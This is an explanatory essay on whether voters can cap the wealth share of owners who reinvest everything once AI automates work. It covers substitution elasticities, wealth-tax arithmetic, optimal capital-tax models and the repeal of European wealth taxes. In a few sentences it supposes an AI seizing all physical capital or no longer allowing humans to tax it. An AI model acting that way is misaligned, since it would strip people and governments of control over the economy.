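# Whether human-centered majorities can tax, regulate or expropriate owners who reinvest for growth

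## The two sides and the argument between them

Capital is everything productive apart from human work, such as buildings, machines, computer chips and software. Its owners receive income from it, which they can spend or use to acquire more capital. Most do some of each, but a few reinvest nearly everything, and their share of all wealth tends to rise. A government can try to stop this rise by taxing these owners, regulating them or taking their property. Economists and writers on AI disagree about whether a democratic majority could do this successfully, and whether it still could if AI systems did most of the work. Much of the recent argument responds to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel.

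A calculation shows why the share of returns that owners reinvest matters. Suppose a fund holds 1 percent of a country's wealth, earns 10 percent a year and reinvests all of it. Everyone else also earns 10 percent but spends half of that return, and nobody saves out of wages. The fund then grows at 10 percent a year and the rest of the country's wealth at 5 percent. After fifty years the fund owns about 9 percent of the total, and after a hundred years slightly more than half.

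The fund in this example is a growth-maximizing principal, or reinvestor. A principal is a person, family, firm, foundation or state on whose behalf assets are held and AI systems act, and a reinvestor is a principal that reinvests nearly all its returns in order to own more later. Real owners come close to this. A family trust can leave a fortune to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. A university endowment can spend a little each year and let the rest compound. Interviewing Trammell and the economist Alex Imas in June 2026, Patel offered Mark Zuckerberg as a third case, saying that as controlling shareholder he could have Meta pay out its profits and spend the money, but that he mostly lets the wealth compound while the company builds data centers.

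Owners may reinvest for reasons other than greed. In the same conversation, Trammell mentioned people who want lasting political or religious influence, and utilitarian philanthropists who would like to fund as many happy lives as possible in the far future.

The other side is a human-centered majority, the part of an electorate that wants wealth used for people's lives and that holds or could hold most of the votes. Its members want schools, care for the old and the sick, and an income for people without work. Money invested in another data center is not available to pay nurses this year, whatever it may earn later.

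Both sides may have AI systems working for them. For simplicity, this section assumes that every such system does what its owner wants, so it covers only the conflict between owners and voters and not any conflict between humans and machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) restricts its survey of policy proposals in a similar way, because an AI that seized all physical capital would make human tax law irrelevant.

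### Why accumulation used to correct itself

For most of modern history, people who accumulated capital also made other people's labor more valuable. Extra hammers are of little use without more workers to swing them, so as capital accumulated, labor became relatively scarce, the return on capital fell, and wages rose.

Economists measure the strength of this effect with the elasticity of substitution, which is how far firms shift between capital and labor when their relative price changes. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2 (Brian Albrecht, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, 2026). Capital and labor are gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

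As capital grows relative to output, its share of income falls if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. In a standard textbook form, output is Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)L^θ)^(1/θ), where K is capital, L is labor, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − θ). If each factor earns what its last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is α(K/Y)^θ, which falls as K/Y grows when θ is negative (gross complements) and rises when θ is positive (gross substitutes). For example, if capital receives 36 percent of income and then doubles relative to output, its share drops to 18 percent with an elasticity of one half and rises to about 51 percent with an elasticity of 2.

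Under gross complements, then, owners who all accumulate faster can end up with less total income. Trammell and Patel compare them to owners of oases in a desert. One owner gains by digging a new well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls further than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks.

This correction affected incomes first, and the ownership of wealth only indirectly. Falling returns slowed the growth of every fortune, while rising wages gave people without fortunes something to save. Someone who reinvested persistently enough could still have increased their share of wealth. According to Trammell, such people have not taken over the economy because heirs squandered their fortunes or foundations spent them.

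The evidence that capital and labor have been complements is good. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily substitute for labor in the United States. They also note that capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent for a very long time, which would be odd if workers were dispensable. But all those estimates come from economies in which machines needed people somewhere along the supply chain. If AI and robots can do every job, including building more robots, capital and labor become gross substitutes, and accumulating capital no longer lowers capital's share of income.

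Growiec and colleagues reach much the same conclusion by a different argument. They separate physical machines from the thinking that directs them, and treat the two as complements even in the far future. Once AI can perform every essential task, firms can copy it onto whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and the share of income going to owners of physical capital tends toward 100 percent. This result depends heavily on AI being able to perform every essential task. If even some still require people, labor keeps a substantial share of income and inequality eventually drifts back toward its level before AI.

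### The thesis and the doubts about it

The title of Trammell and Patel's essay refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), in which Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, for the reasons just given, but will probably be right about a fully automated future. They argue that without a global, steeply progressive tax on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition to full automation, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who save the most and invest for the longest term.

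They start from how unequal ownership is today. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution is at 0.42, wealth is at 0.75 and ownership of public stock is above 0.9. If wages fade away, people's incomes will depend on what they own. If everyone then faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

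It would not settle there, in their view, because saving rates and returns differ. People who save more pull away from the rest, and falling returns do not slow them. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. AI might even end the old pattern of heirs spending down fortunes, if founders can hold an AI trustee to a savings policy more tightly than they could hold a grandchild.

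Trammell has since softened part of this. In the June 2026 interview, he guessed that ordinary savers would find it easier over time to buy a share of the whole economy, since the leading AI companies seemed likely to go public and AI could cut the cost of disclosure. That would narrow the gap in returns but not the gap in saving, and the calculation about the fund with 1 percent needed only a gap in saving.

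Albrecht doubts that capital's share of income would reach 100 percent. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to accumulate forever, which happens only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. Rapid progress raises depreciation because it makes last year's chips obsolete. If depreciation is 30 percent and savers demand 3 percent, each new machine must earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70 or 80 percent of income.

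That is a fair objection to the most extreme version of the thesis, but it does less to settle the dispute between owners and voters. Albrecht assumes a typical saver with a fixed level of patience. A reinvestor is by definition unusually patient, and will keep buying when returns are so low that everyone else prefers to spend. Ownership of capital could therefore keep getting more concentrated even after the total stock levels off.

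Imas raised a different doubt, about what people want to buy. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print and valued a unique print far more highly if a human had made it. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI print didn't change. If people will pay for human involvement in medicine or teaching in the same way, labor could keep a large share of income even when machines can do everything. Trammell replied that tastes differ, and that the owner who never tires of acquiring more capital will save more and end up with most of the wealth. That owner's tastes would then determine most of the economy's spending, and very little would go to teachers. Imas accepted that a taste for accumulation as such would have this result, but thought it rare, because tycoons have historically wanted admiration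 and built libraries to get it. Since growth compounds, a few exceptions may still be enough, given time and heirs or trustees who keep reinvesting after the owners die.

The sharpest reply came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (January 2026). He grants that the conclusion follows from the premises as basic math, but he disputes the premises, several of which the essay leaves unstated: that humans go on owning most capital and making sensible decisions about it, that states respect property claims of any size indefinitely, and that a government exists which can impose and collect taxes. AI systems that obey their owners would answer the first doubt but not the other two, which concern the state. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution, including confiscation of the largest fortunes, if voters keep real control. But he thinks an electorate with neither economic nor military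 weight is unlikely to hold power, and whoever does hold it will decide whether to redistribute.

### Raising money and capping a share

A cap on accumulation is any rule that stops a reinvestor's share of total wealth from rising. Many taxes on the rich would not do that. In autumn 2025, French legislators debated reducing the national debt with a minimum tax of 2 percent a year on fortunes of at least €100 million, according to *Gabriel Zucman* (2026), Prospect's interview with the economist behind the idea. An owner who earns 7 percent a year and spends almost nothing would still grow about 5 percent richer each year after paying it. The rate that would hold the owner's share steady depends on returns and on how fast other people's wealth grows.

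Trammell and Patel note that in an economy where capital alone drives growth, a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds paid out equally to everyone, would discourage neither work nor saving. But capital would still become completely concentrated in the limit, because reinvestors consume very little and so pay very little tax for as long as they keep reinvesting.

Voters who care only about living standards might accept this. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which taxes and subsidies on wages can leave every group of workers better off as AI raises output, with no limit on anyone's fortune. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would keep everybody comfortable in a vastly richer world, and says he would happily live well while others owned galaxies. But he concedes that people have good reason to fear inequality, because wealth turns into power.

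That concession is the main argument for a cap. Growiec and colleagues consider a fully automated economy in which the state taxes capital income at close to 100 percent and shares out the proceeds. Incomes become equal, but a narrow group still owns the capital and has a strong incentive to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Giving each citizen a stake in the capital that they cannot sell removes much of that incentive. Epoch AI similarly argues in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that citizens have more control over capital through a public investment fund or personal stakes than through a monthly check.

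A cap on a reinvestor's share can also cost more than a tax meant to raise revenue. Albrecht argues that if owners respond to a tax on capital by building less of it, wages fall for as long as workers depend on machines to be productive. A finance minister would count the lost investment as a failure of the tax, but someone trying to limit a reinvestor's share would count some of it as a success, even though workers would bear part of the loss.

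Governments can pursue either aim by several means. Taxation takes a set part of an owner's income or wealth and leaves the owner in charge of the rest. Regulation restricts what owners may do, for instance by limiting how long a trust can last or how large a firm can grow. Expropriation takes the property itself, with full, partial or no compensation. These categories can overlap. Trammell and Patel suggest requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum part of their wealth each year, as US foundations already must, and they note that if the state confiscates any shortfall, the rule amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level. Mowshowitz objects that nobody could define "spending" well enough to enforce the rule, and that it would reward colossal waste.

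### The four premises

The hopeful view is that voters can win this conflict. Trammell and Patel themselves hold part of this view. They expect automation to make redistribution easier for as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and because the public regards income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. The full hopeful view requires four things to be true.

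1. Some instrument is strong enough to cap accumulation.
2. Reinvestors cannot escape it.
3. Majorities choose to use it.
4. Majorities can still enforce it once reinvestors own most capital and most AI labor.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. US foundations must spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but even full compliance would hardly slow their growth if capital earned several times that much. A far stronger tax might fail because it applied in only one country, since owners can put a factory that needs no workers almost anywhere. Voters might be able to pass an effective tax that owners couldn't escape, and choose not to. Mowshowitz doubts that people living in real abundance would demand anything close to equality. A cap that had worked for decades might lapse once voters lost the leverage they had when their labor was needed.

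The fourth premise also depends on when the other three come true. If a majority imposes an effective cap early, reinvestors never own most capital. If it waits until they do, it faces the hardest case, which is imposing the cap on owners who already control most of the economy.

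## How large a tax must be to stop a reinvestor's share from rising

To stop a reinvestor's share of all wealth from rising, a tax has to close the gap between the reinvestor's growth rate and everyone else's. Suppose that all wealth earns the same yearly return, r, and that nobody saves out of wages. Reinvestors save their whole return, so their wealth grows at rate r. Other owners save a fraction s of theirs, so their wealth grows at rate sr. The gap is (1 − s)r. If the government taxes reinvestors' wealth at that rate each year and spends the money, both groups' wealth grows at rate sr and their shares stay level.

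If other owners save half of their return, s is 0.5. The annual wealth tax that holds the reinvestor's share steady is (1 − s)r, which is 2.5 percent when the return r is 5 percent. At a return of 30 percent, which is conceivable if machines can build more machines without human help, the tax is 15 percent. In both cases, the tax takes a fraction 1 − s of the return, or 50 percent.

A fixed-rate wealth tax can therefore become too weak if returns rise. If returns rose from 5 to 30 percent under a 2.5 percent tax, reinvestors' wealth would grow by 27.5 percent a year and everyone else's by 15 percent. A 50 percent tax on returns would still stop reinvestors' share from rising, but the tax office would have to measure each year's return, including gains on unsold shares. The 2 percent minimum tax that French legislators debated would fall slightly short at a 5 percent return and far short at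 30 percent.

The tax rate also has to be higher if reinvestors earn higher returns than other people. If a large fund earns 7 percent and reinvests it all, while small savers earn 5 percent and save half of it, the fund's wealth grows 4.5 percentage points faster. A tax would have to take 64 percent of the fund's return to close that gap.

All of this assumes that only reinvestors pay the tax. If instead all owners earn 5 percent and pay a 2.5 percent wealth tax, and other owners save half of what remains, reinvestors' wealth grows at 2.5 percent and other owners' at 1.25 percent. The tax halves the gap between their growth rates, but only a tax that took the whole return would close it. To stop the reinvestors' share from rising, a tax that leaves owners some return must therefore fall more heavily on reinvestors than on others. Because a tax office can measure wealth more easily than an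 intention to reinvest, that probably means a rate that rises with wealth.

### Spending the proceeds or saving them

If the government puts the revenue into a public investment fund, a lower rate is enough, because each dollar taken from the reinvestors adds to everyone else's wealth. Let x be the reinvestors' share of all wealth, and suppose the fund saves a fraction s of its later returns, as other owners do. The tax that holds the share steady is then (1 − s)r(1 − x). When reinvestors own 1 percent of all wealth, this is almost the same rate as before. When they own half, it is half the earlier rate, or 1.25 percent at a 5 percent return and 7.5 percent at a 30 percent return. A government gains little by waiting for the lower rate, though, because it would then be holding the reinvestors' share at half of all wealth instead of 1 percent.

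If a public fund reinvested all its returns, the tax needed to stop the private reinvestors' share from rising would fall as the fund grew, and would approach zero once the fund and the private reinvestors owned nearly everything. But a human-centered majority would want to spend some of the returns, for example on hospitals or support for people without work, and the more it spent, the higher the tax would have to be.

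Giving the capital to citizens as personal stakes has a similar problem. Growiec and colleagues argue that such stakes reduce income inequality only if people can neither sell them nor accumulate more of them. If people could sell, those short of cash would, and reinvestors would be the most persistent buyers.

### One-time levies

A one-time levy lowers a reinvestor's share once but does not change the growth gap. Suppose the levy is 5 percent, the rate in California's proposed tax on billionaires. If growth is continuous and the government spends the proceeds, the number of years the owner needs to regain the old position relative to everyone else is ln(1/0.95) divided by the gap. That is about two years at a 2.5-point gap and about four months at a 15-point gap.

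Japan imposed a much larger levy in 1946–47, with a top rate of 90 percent (Hemel 2024, *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*). A 90 percent levy would undo 92 years of divergence at the smaller gap but only about 15 years at the larger one.

Economists like one-time levies in principle because a tax on past saving can't discourage it. Hemel contrasts two results from models in which people work in a first period and live off their savings in a second. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz (1976) found that a benevolent government setting taxes at the start would not tax capital at all, while Stanley Fischer (1980) found that the same government would want to take all of it if it chose at the end. Savers can foresee this, so a levy won't discourage saving only if the government can convince them that it won't happen again. A government that wants to cap an owner's share can't honestly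 promise that, because it has to repeat the levy. A 5 percent levy every two years is in effect a yearly tax of about 2.5 percent.

Inheritance taxes are also levied at long intervals, but they may do less damage. Trammell and Patel note that people seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own spending, and that around half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. But a tax collected once every thirty years must offset thirty years of divergence, which takes about 53 percent of the estate at a 2.5-point gap and about 99 percent at a 15-point gap. Foundations and perpetual trusts would not pay at all unless the law set a date for the tax, because there is no death to trigger it.

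### Taxing what owners spend

A consumption tax collects far less from a reinvestor than is needed to keep the reinvestor's share from rising. Suppose an owner with $1 billion earns 5 percent, or $50 million a year, and spends $1 million of it. A tax would have to take $25 million a year to hold this owner's share steady. A 100 percent consumption tax, which doubles the price of everything the owner buys, would raise at most $1 million.

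Many economists would still choose the consumption tax, because it doesn't penalize people for spending later. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth. If the consumption tax rate is τ, the equivalent rate on each is τ/(1 + τ), so a 100 percent consumption tax has the same effect as taking half of existing wealth and half of future wages. In an economy that no longer needs labor, a government that kept raising the consumption tax and sharing out the revenue could bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it liked.

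For a reinvestor, however, this equivalence covers only what the fortune could buy. The state collects the tax when the owner spends, so an owner who never spends keeps the whole fortune and the control that comes with it. This is why the flat consumption tax that Trammell and Patel consider fails as a cap. They conclude that anyone who dislikes concentrated wealth for political reasons needs a tax code under which the present value of a person's future taxes, as a share of their wealth, rises with wealth.

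A consumption tax with rates that rise with spending might not meet that requirement. Trammell and Patel think it would work much like a progressive tax on capital income, reasoning that people eventually consume every dollar they invest, but they worry that the rich would postpone their spending until a later government lowered the rate. Waiting would be a sacrifice for ordinary rich people but not for reinvestors, who had no plans to spend.

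### The harvesting model

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing capital directly once consumption taxes can no longer reach most of what the economy produces. They treat this as a harvesting problem, in which people decide how much of a growing stock to take now and how much to leave to grow.

In their model, a single AI entity owns all the capital. The entity can represent either an autonomous machine or a few owners who are already so rich that extra consumption means almost nothing to them. The second reading is close to a world in which reinvestors have ended up with all the capital.

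Each year the entity starts with capital K and has resources of AK, where A counts both new output and the capital that hasn't worn out. It spends dK on its own purposes. The government cannot tax this spending, and people don't benefit from it. The entity chooses d to maximize the sum of γᵗ ln(dₜKₜ) over all future years t, where γ is a number below 1 that measures its patience. It does best by spending a fraction 1 − γ of its resources every year, whatever the tax rate. That leaves γAK. The government takes a fraction τ of this for people to consume, and the rest becomes next year's capital. Capital is therefore multiplied by (1 − τ)γA each year.

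The government chooses τ to maximize people's well-being, which is the sum of βᵗ ln(cₜ), where c is their consumption and β measures their patience. A higher tax gives them more this year but leaves less capital to tax next year. The best rate is 1 − β, or 4 percent if people value next year's well-being at 96 percent of this year's. Neither A nor γ affects this rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need the extra consumption less. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel out.

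If people are less willing to shift consumption between years, the second effect is stronger and they should take more now. Economists measure this willingness by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. The general formula is τ = 1 − β^σ(γA)^(σ−1). With β = 0.96, σ = 0.5 and γA = 1.2, which means capital would grow 20 percent a year without the tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

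Both rates are heavier than they look because the tax falls on the entity's whole remaining stock, like a wealth tax. The 4 percent rate takes about a quarter of the 20 percent growth, and the 11 percent rate takes nearly two thirds. Capital still grows by about 15 percent a year under the first and 7 percent under the second. Stopping that growth would take a rate of about 17 percent, at which 1.2 × (1 − τ) equals 1. The table shows how the tax affects people's consumption if the entity begins with 100 units of capital.

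| Yearly tax | Growth of capital | People's consumption at the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15% | 4.8 | 81 |
| 11% | 7% | 12.7 | 52 |
| 17% | 0% | 20 | 20 |

The tax that is best for human consumption therefore lets the entity keep accumulating capital, because a larger entity yields more tax revenue. People in the model own no capital, so the entity's share stays at 100 percent throughout. If people did own some and their wealth grew by 10 percent a year, the entity's share would rise under the 4 percent tax and fall under the 11 percent tax, though Korinek and Lockwood chose the 11 percent rate for a different purpose.

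Their calculation also assumes that the government will always be able to tax. The economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxation would mean much if humans were no longer in charge, and asks why the AI would allow it. To add this risk to the model, suppose that each year there is a chance h that people permanently lose the power to tax and must live on a fixed income that doesn't depend on the entity's capital. In the logarithmic case, the best rate becomes 1 − β(1 − h), because people should care less about future revenue they may never collect. At h = 5 percent, the rate roughly doubles, to 9 percent. At h of about 13 percent, it reaches the rate that stops capital growing. If the risk itself increases with the entity's wealth, the argument for taxing more early is stronger still.

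### Whether capital should be taxed at all

The best-known theoretical objection to taxing capital comes from papers by Kenneth Judd (1985) and Christophe Chamley (1986), who concluded that the tax should eventually fall to zero. Judd's result is more surprising because he divides society into capitalists who do all the saving and workers who own nothing, and still finds that a government acting for the workers should stop taxing capital in the long run.

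The usual intuition is that a tax on returns compounds. At 5 percent a year, a dollar grows to $11.47 in fifty years. If the government taxes each year's return at 50 percent, it grows to only $3.44. The tax has taken 70 percent of what the saver would have had, while someone who spent the dollar at once paid nothing. Korinek and Lockwood give a modern form of the argument for economies where people do eventually consume their wealth. They assume, among other things, that nobody has trouble borrowing, and conclude that a government can make some people better off and nobody worse off by replacing any constant tax on capital income with higher consumption taxes and adjusted wage taxes. They make an exception when practical limits keep the consumption tax low, because a tax on capital is then worthwhile as a second-best way to redistribute.

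The economist John Cochrane (2020) considers the rule against taxing investment returns solid, though he acknowledges that many theorists have tried to overturn it. He reasons that governments should tax things that don't respond to taxes, and that savers can respond a great deal by consuming more and investing less.

The most damaging challenge to the zero-tax result used the original models. In *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, Straub and Werning (2020) found that Judd's proof assumed the economy would settle into a particular kind of steady state, which it often does not do under the best policy. For a government that cares only about workers, the best tax on capital rises over time and stays high if capitalists' intertemporal elasticity is below 1, which most economists think more realistic. This is because such capitalists save more now when they expect high taxes later, which gives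 workers more machines to work with in the meantime. In one simulation with an elasticity of 0.8, the yearly tax eventually approaches 85 percent of wealth. When the elasticity is above 1, the tax does fall to zero, but this can take centuries.

With an elasticity of 1, Straub and Werning find a long-run tax of 1 − β in Judd's economy, the same as in Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting model. In both, people who don't own capital can save only by leaving wealth with an owner today so they can take more later. Diminishing returns eventually stop capital from growing in Judd's economy anyway, but returns never diminish in Korinek and Lockwood's, so capital keeps growing forever at the same tax rate.

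None of these results is a safe guide to an actual tax rate. Straub and Werning's high-tax path eventually drives workers' consumption toward zero, which no electorate would knowingly choose. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High* (2020), argues that an oddity in the mathematics of infinity produces both the zero tax and the very high one, and that this oddity matters little for real policy. Still, the old models don't prove that taxing capital is always a mistake, even for workers.

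The case for a high tax also depends on whose welfare the government counts. Korinek and Lockwood give the owner's welfare no weight, and so do Straub and Werning in their main results. That is harsh when the owner is a person, but easier to accept when it is a corporation or a perpetual trust, which has no welfare of its own, although its beneficiaries do. If a reinvesting foundation will spend its fortune on people in the far future, taxing it now leaves less for them, and these models don't count that loss.

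### Who bears the cost

Albrecht warns that a capital tax can lower wages because savers respond to it by saving less. Suppose they insist on a return of 3 percent after tax. If the government taxes returns at 50 percent, capital must earn 6 percent before tax. Capital earns more when there is less of it, so savers let the stock shrink until the return reaches 6 percent. They still get 3 percent after tax, but workers have fewer machines to work with and earn lower wages. The easier it is for firms to switch between machines and people, the more capital they shed when its cost rises. Albrecht concludes that the features of AI that would make fortunes grow quickly would also make taxing them more harmful to workers. A worldwide agreement would stop capital from moving to another country, but savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

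This argument is strong against a general tax on capital but weaker against a tax that falls only on reinvestors, who by definition don't start spending when returns fall. Untaxed savers who are satisfied with 3 percent would also buy more capital whenever the return rose above that level. On Albrecht's assumptions, the tax therefore could not hold the return above 3 percent for long, and it would mainly change who owns the machines. However, other savers can make up the loss fairly soon only if reinvestors own a small share of capital, such as a tenth. If reinvestors own most of it, wages could stay low for many years.

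Rapid obsolescence would also reduce the tax's effect if owners can deduct depreciation before paying. With Albrecht's 30 percent depreciation, the 50 percent tax raises what a machine must earn each year from 33 to 36 percent of its value, or by about a tenth. If machines lose only 5 percent of their value a year, the same tax raises the required earnings from 8 to 11 percent, or by more than a third.

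Once the economy no longer needs workers, there are few wages left to protect, and the tax does its harm by slowing growth. Trammell and Patel think this harm would be much larger than it is today. Less saving permanently slows growth when growth comes from capital building more capital, whereas it only makes a country poorer than it would have been when growth depends mainly on better technology.

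The formula for holding a share steady can be used to estimate the size of this loss. Suppose reinvestors own half of all wealth, returns are 30 percent, and other owners save half of theirs. Without a tax, total wealth grows at 22.5 percent a year. With the 15 percent tax on reinvestors and the proceeds spent, it grows at 15 percent. If the government instead used the 7.5 percent tax and saved the proceeds, the shares would stay level and total wealth would still grow at 22.5 percent, but people would have less to spend in the meantime. Even at the slower rate, wealth would double about every five years, and Weinzierl regards discouraged investment as at most a minor concern in a world of such abundance. He thinks the greater benefit of taxing capital may be that people see the whole political and economic system as legitimate.

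## Wealth taxes in Europe and why most were repealed

Denmark taxed large fortunes at 2.2 percent a year until 1988, and Spain's top national rate was 2.5 percent in 2017. These rates are close to the 2.5 percent that would hold a reinvestor's share steady in the earlier example with a 5 percent return. But exemptions and ceilings let some of the largest owners pay far less, and most European governments have repealed their wealth taxes.

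### How a wealth tax works

Under an annual wealth tax, a household pays a percentage of its net wealth (assets minus debts) above a threshold. If the rate is 1 percent and the threshold is €1 million, a household with €2 million owes €10,000, or 0.5 percent of its wealth, and a household with €100 million owes €990,000, or 0.99 percent.

Wealth tax thresholds have varied widely. In 2017, a single person started paying at a net wealth of about €68,000 in the Swiss canton of Zurich and €1.3 million in France, according to the OECD chapter *Net wealth tax design issues* (2018). Fewer than 1 percent of French households paid the tax, compared with 30 percent of taxpayers in the canton of Bern.

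The tax also depends on what counts as wealth and how the tax office values it. Shares traded on a stock exchange have a known price, but shares in private companies don't. Spain generally used the value in a company's audited accounts, which can be far below what a buyer would pay for a growing business. Norway counted a family's main home at a quarter of its estimated market value. Nearly every country left out pension savings.

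For owners who reinvest, the most important question is how a wealth tax treats business assets. France, Spain and Sweden exempted these assets under certain conditions to encourage people to start and expand companies. France required the owner to help run the company and usually to hold at least 25 percent of it. Spain introduced its exemption in 1994 for managers who owned at least 15 percent of a firm and earned most of their income there, and later lowered the required stake to 5 percent. The OECD cites research by the economists Facundo Alvaredo and Emmanuel Saez, who found that wealthy Spaniards reorganized their businesses to qualify, which steadily eroded the tax.

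Many countries also limited a person's total tax bill to a share of their income, so that nobody would have to sell a farm or a company to pay. This ceiling favored people who reinvested. Suppose a French owner had €100 million in shares that didn't qualify for the business exemption. At the top rate of 1.5 percent, the wealth tax would be a little under €1.5 million. But if the companies kept their profits and the owner's taxable income was €400,000, the French ceiling of 75 percent would limit the combined income and wealth tax to €300,000, or 0.3 percent of the fortune. An owner who took the profits out to spend them would have a much higher ceiling.

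France tried to stop owners from storing income in holding companies to avoid tax, but from 2017 tax officials could count that income only if they proved that this was the owner's purpose. Spain had a simpler safeguard, which required owners to pay at least a fifth of their original wealth tax bill, however low their income.

| Country and year | Top rate | Business assets | Ceiling tied to income |
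|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1988 | 2.2% | Partly discounted | Yes |
| Sweden, 2006 | 1.5% | Exempt for main owners | Yes |
| France, 2017 | 1.5% | Exempt for owner-managers | 75% of income |
| Spain, 2017 | 2.5% | Exempt for owner-managers | 60% of income, with a minimum payment |
| Norway, 2017 | 0.85% | Partly discounted | No |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 0.13% to 1%, depending on canton | Partly discounted | In some cantons |

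### The decline since 1990

Twelve OECD countries taxed individuals' net wealth in 1990, and only four did in 2017: France, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. France ended its tax in 2018. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, still counts four because Colombia, which also has a wealth tax, has since joined the OECD.

A few governments restored their wealth taxes when they needed money. Iceland repealed its tax in 2006 and brought it back from 2010 to 2014, after its banking crisis. Spain reduced everyone's bill to zero in 2008, restored the tax in 2011 as a temporary measure, and then kept it.

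Wealth taxes raised little outside Switzerland. The OECD reports that in 2016 they brought in 0.2 percent of GDP in Spain and 1 percent in Switzerland. Between 1970 and 2010, household wealth in eight large economies rose by almost 80 percent relative to national income, but wealth tax revenue stayed flat or fell in most countries that had the tax. The OECD says this happened because governments weakened the taxes and failed to update property values, and because owners found ways to avoid paying.

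Switzerland's wealth tax raises more revenue because it applies to many more people, at low rates. The country doesn't tax most private capital gains, so the wealth tax partly replaces a tax that other countries have. In 2023 the wealth tax raised €9.5 billion, or 4.3 percent of all Swiss tax revenue, according to Euronews (2025).

Governments that repealed their wealth taxes usually cited the risk that capital would leave, the cost of administration and disappointing revenue. How much each reason mattered varied by country.

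### Four repeals

In Germany, unfair valuation was the decisive reason the wealth tax ended. The tax office valued houses and land using figures from 1964, but it valued shares and bank deposits at current prices. Equally wealthy people could therefore owe very different amounts depending on what they owned. In June 1995, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this violated the principle of equal treatment and gave parliament until the end of 1996 to correct it. Parliament could have ordered new valuations, but the ruling made the tax easy to end because it would lapse if parliament did nothing. The governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats let the deadline pass, and the states stopped collecting the tax in 1997.

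The court also suggested that all taxes together should take no more than about half of the return a person could expect from their wealth, but it later declined to treat this as a general limit. Such a limit would have prevented Germany from imposing a cap that took half of an owner's return on top of ordinary income tax.

The cause of Denmark's repeal is harder to identify. A Conservative-led government cut the rate from 2.2 to 1 percent between 1989 and 1991 and doubled the threshold for married couples. A government led by Social Democrats abolished the tax in 1997. Revenue had been declining, but the rate cut alone would have reduced it. By then, support for lower taxes on capital had spread well beyond the right, in Denmark and elsewhere. Across the OECD, the average top rate of income tax fell from about 66 percent in 1981 to 41 percent in 2008. According to estimates the OECD cites,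 Scandinavians keep a smaller share of their wealth in tax havens than other Europeans do, which is some reason to doubt that wealth hidden abroad made the Danish tax unworkable.

Sweden weakened its wealth tax long before repealing it. Magnus Henrekson and Gunnar Du Rietz (2014), in *The Rise and Fall of Swedish Wealth Taxation*, traced the rules back to 1911. For owners of large firms, the effective rate peaked in 1973. Parliament exempted private businesses in 1991 and later exempted the main owners of listed companies. Many of the richest Swedes then owed little on their largest holdings, while a single person with €170,000 in taxable savings and property still owed tax. The tax raised only about 0.2 percent of GDP in its last years, and a newly elected center-right government abolished it in 2007.

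Fear that owners would leave probably mattered most in Sweden, though mainly because it led to the exemptions. Its effect is hard to separate from that of lobbying, because owners' strongest argument for an exemption was that they and their companies might otherwise leave. Once the exemptions existed, the tax seemed unfair even to people who supported taxing wealth, and the state lost little revenue by repealing it.

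France narrowed its wealth tax even though polls had consistently found majority support for it and its revenue had grown over time. Emmanuel Macron promised in his 2017 presidential campaign to limit the tax to real estate, arguing that this would encourage the rich to stay and invest in companies. The change took effect in 2018, and an owner who reinvests and holds shares rather than buildings now pays nothing under the tax. By 2023 it produced 0.2 percent of French tax revenue, compared with 0.5 percent for the old tax in 2016.

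### Whether these taxes slowed accumulation

A wealth tax can reduce the wealth people report by taking some of their money, even if they behave as before. It may also lead them to save less. They may hide assets, move them into exempt categories or put a lower value on a private company. A tax can cap wealth only if it reduces what people own, but tax records often show only what they report.

Some people may save more because of a wealth tax, since someone who wants a certain sum for retirement has to set aside more each year if the state takes part of it. Economists therefore can't tell from theory alone whether the tax reduces saving, so they have looked for reforms that changed the tax for some people and not others.

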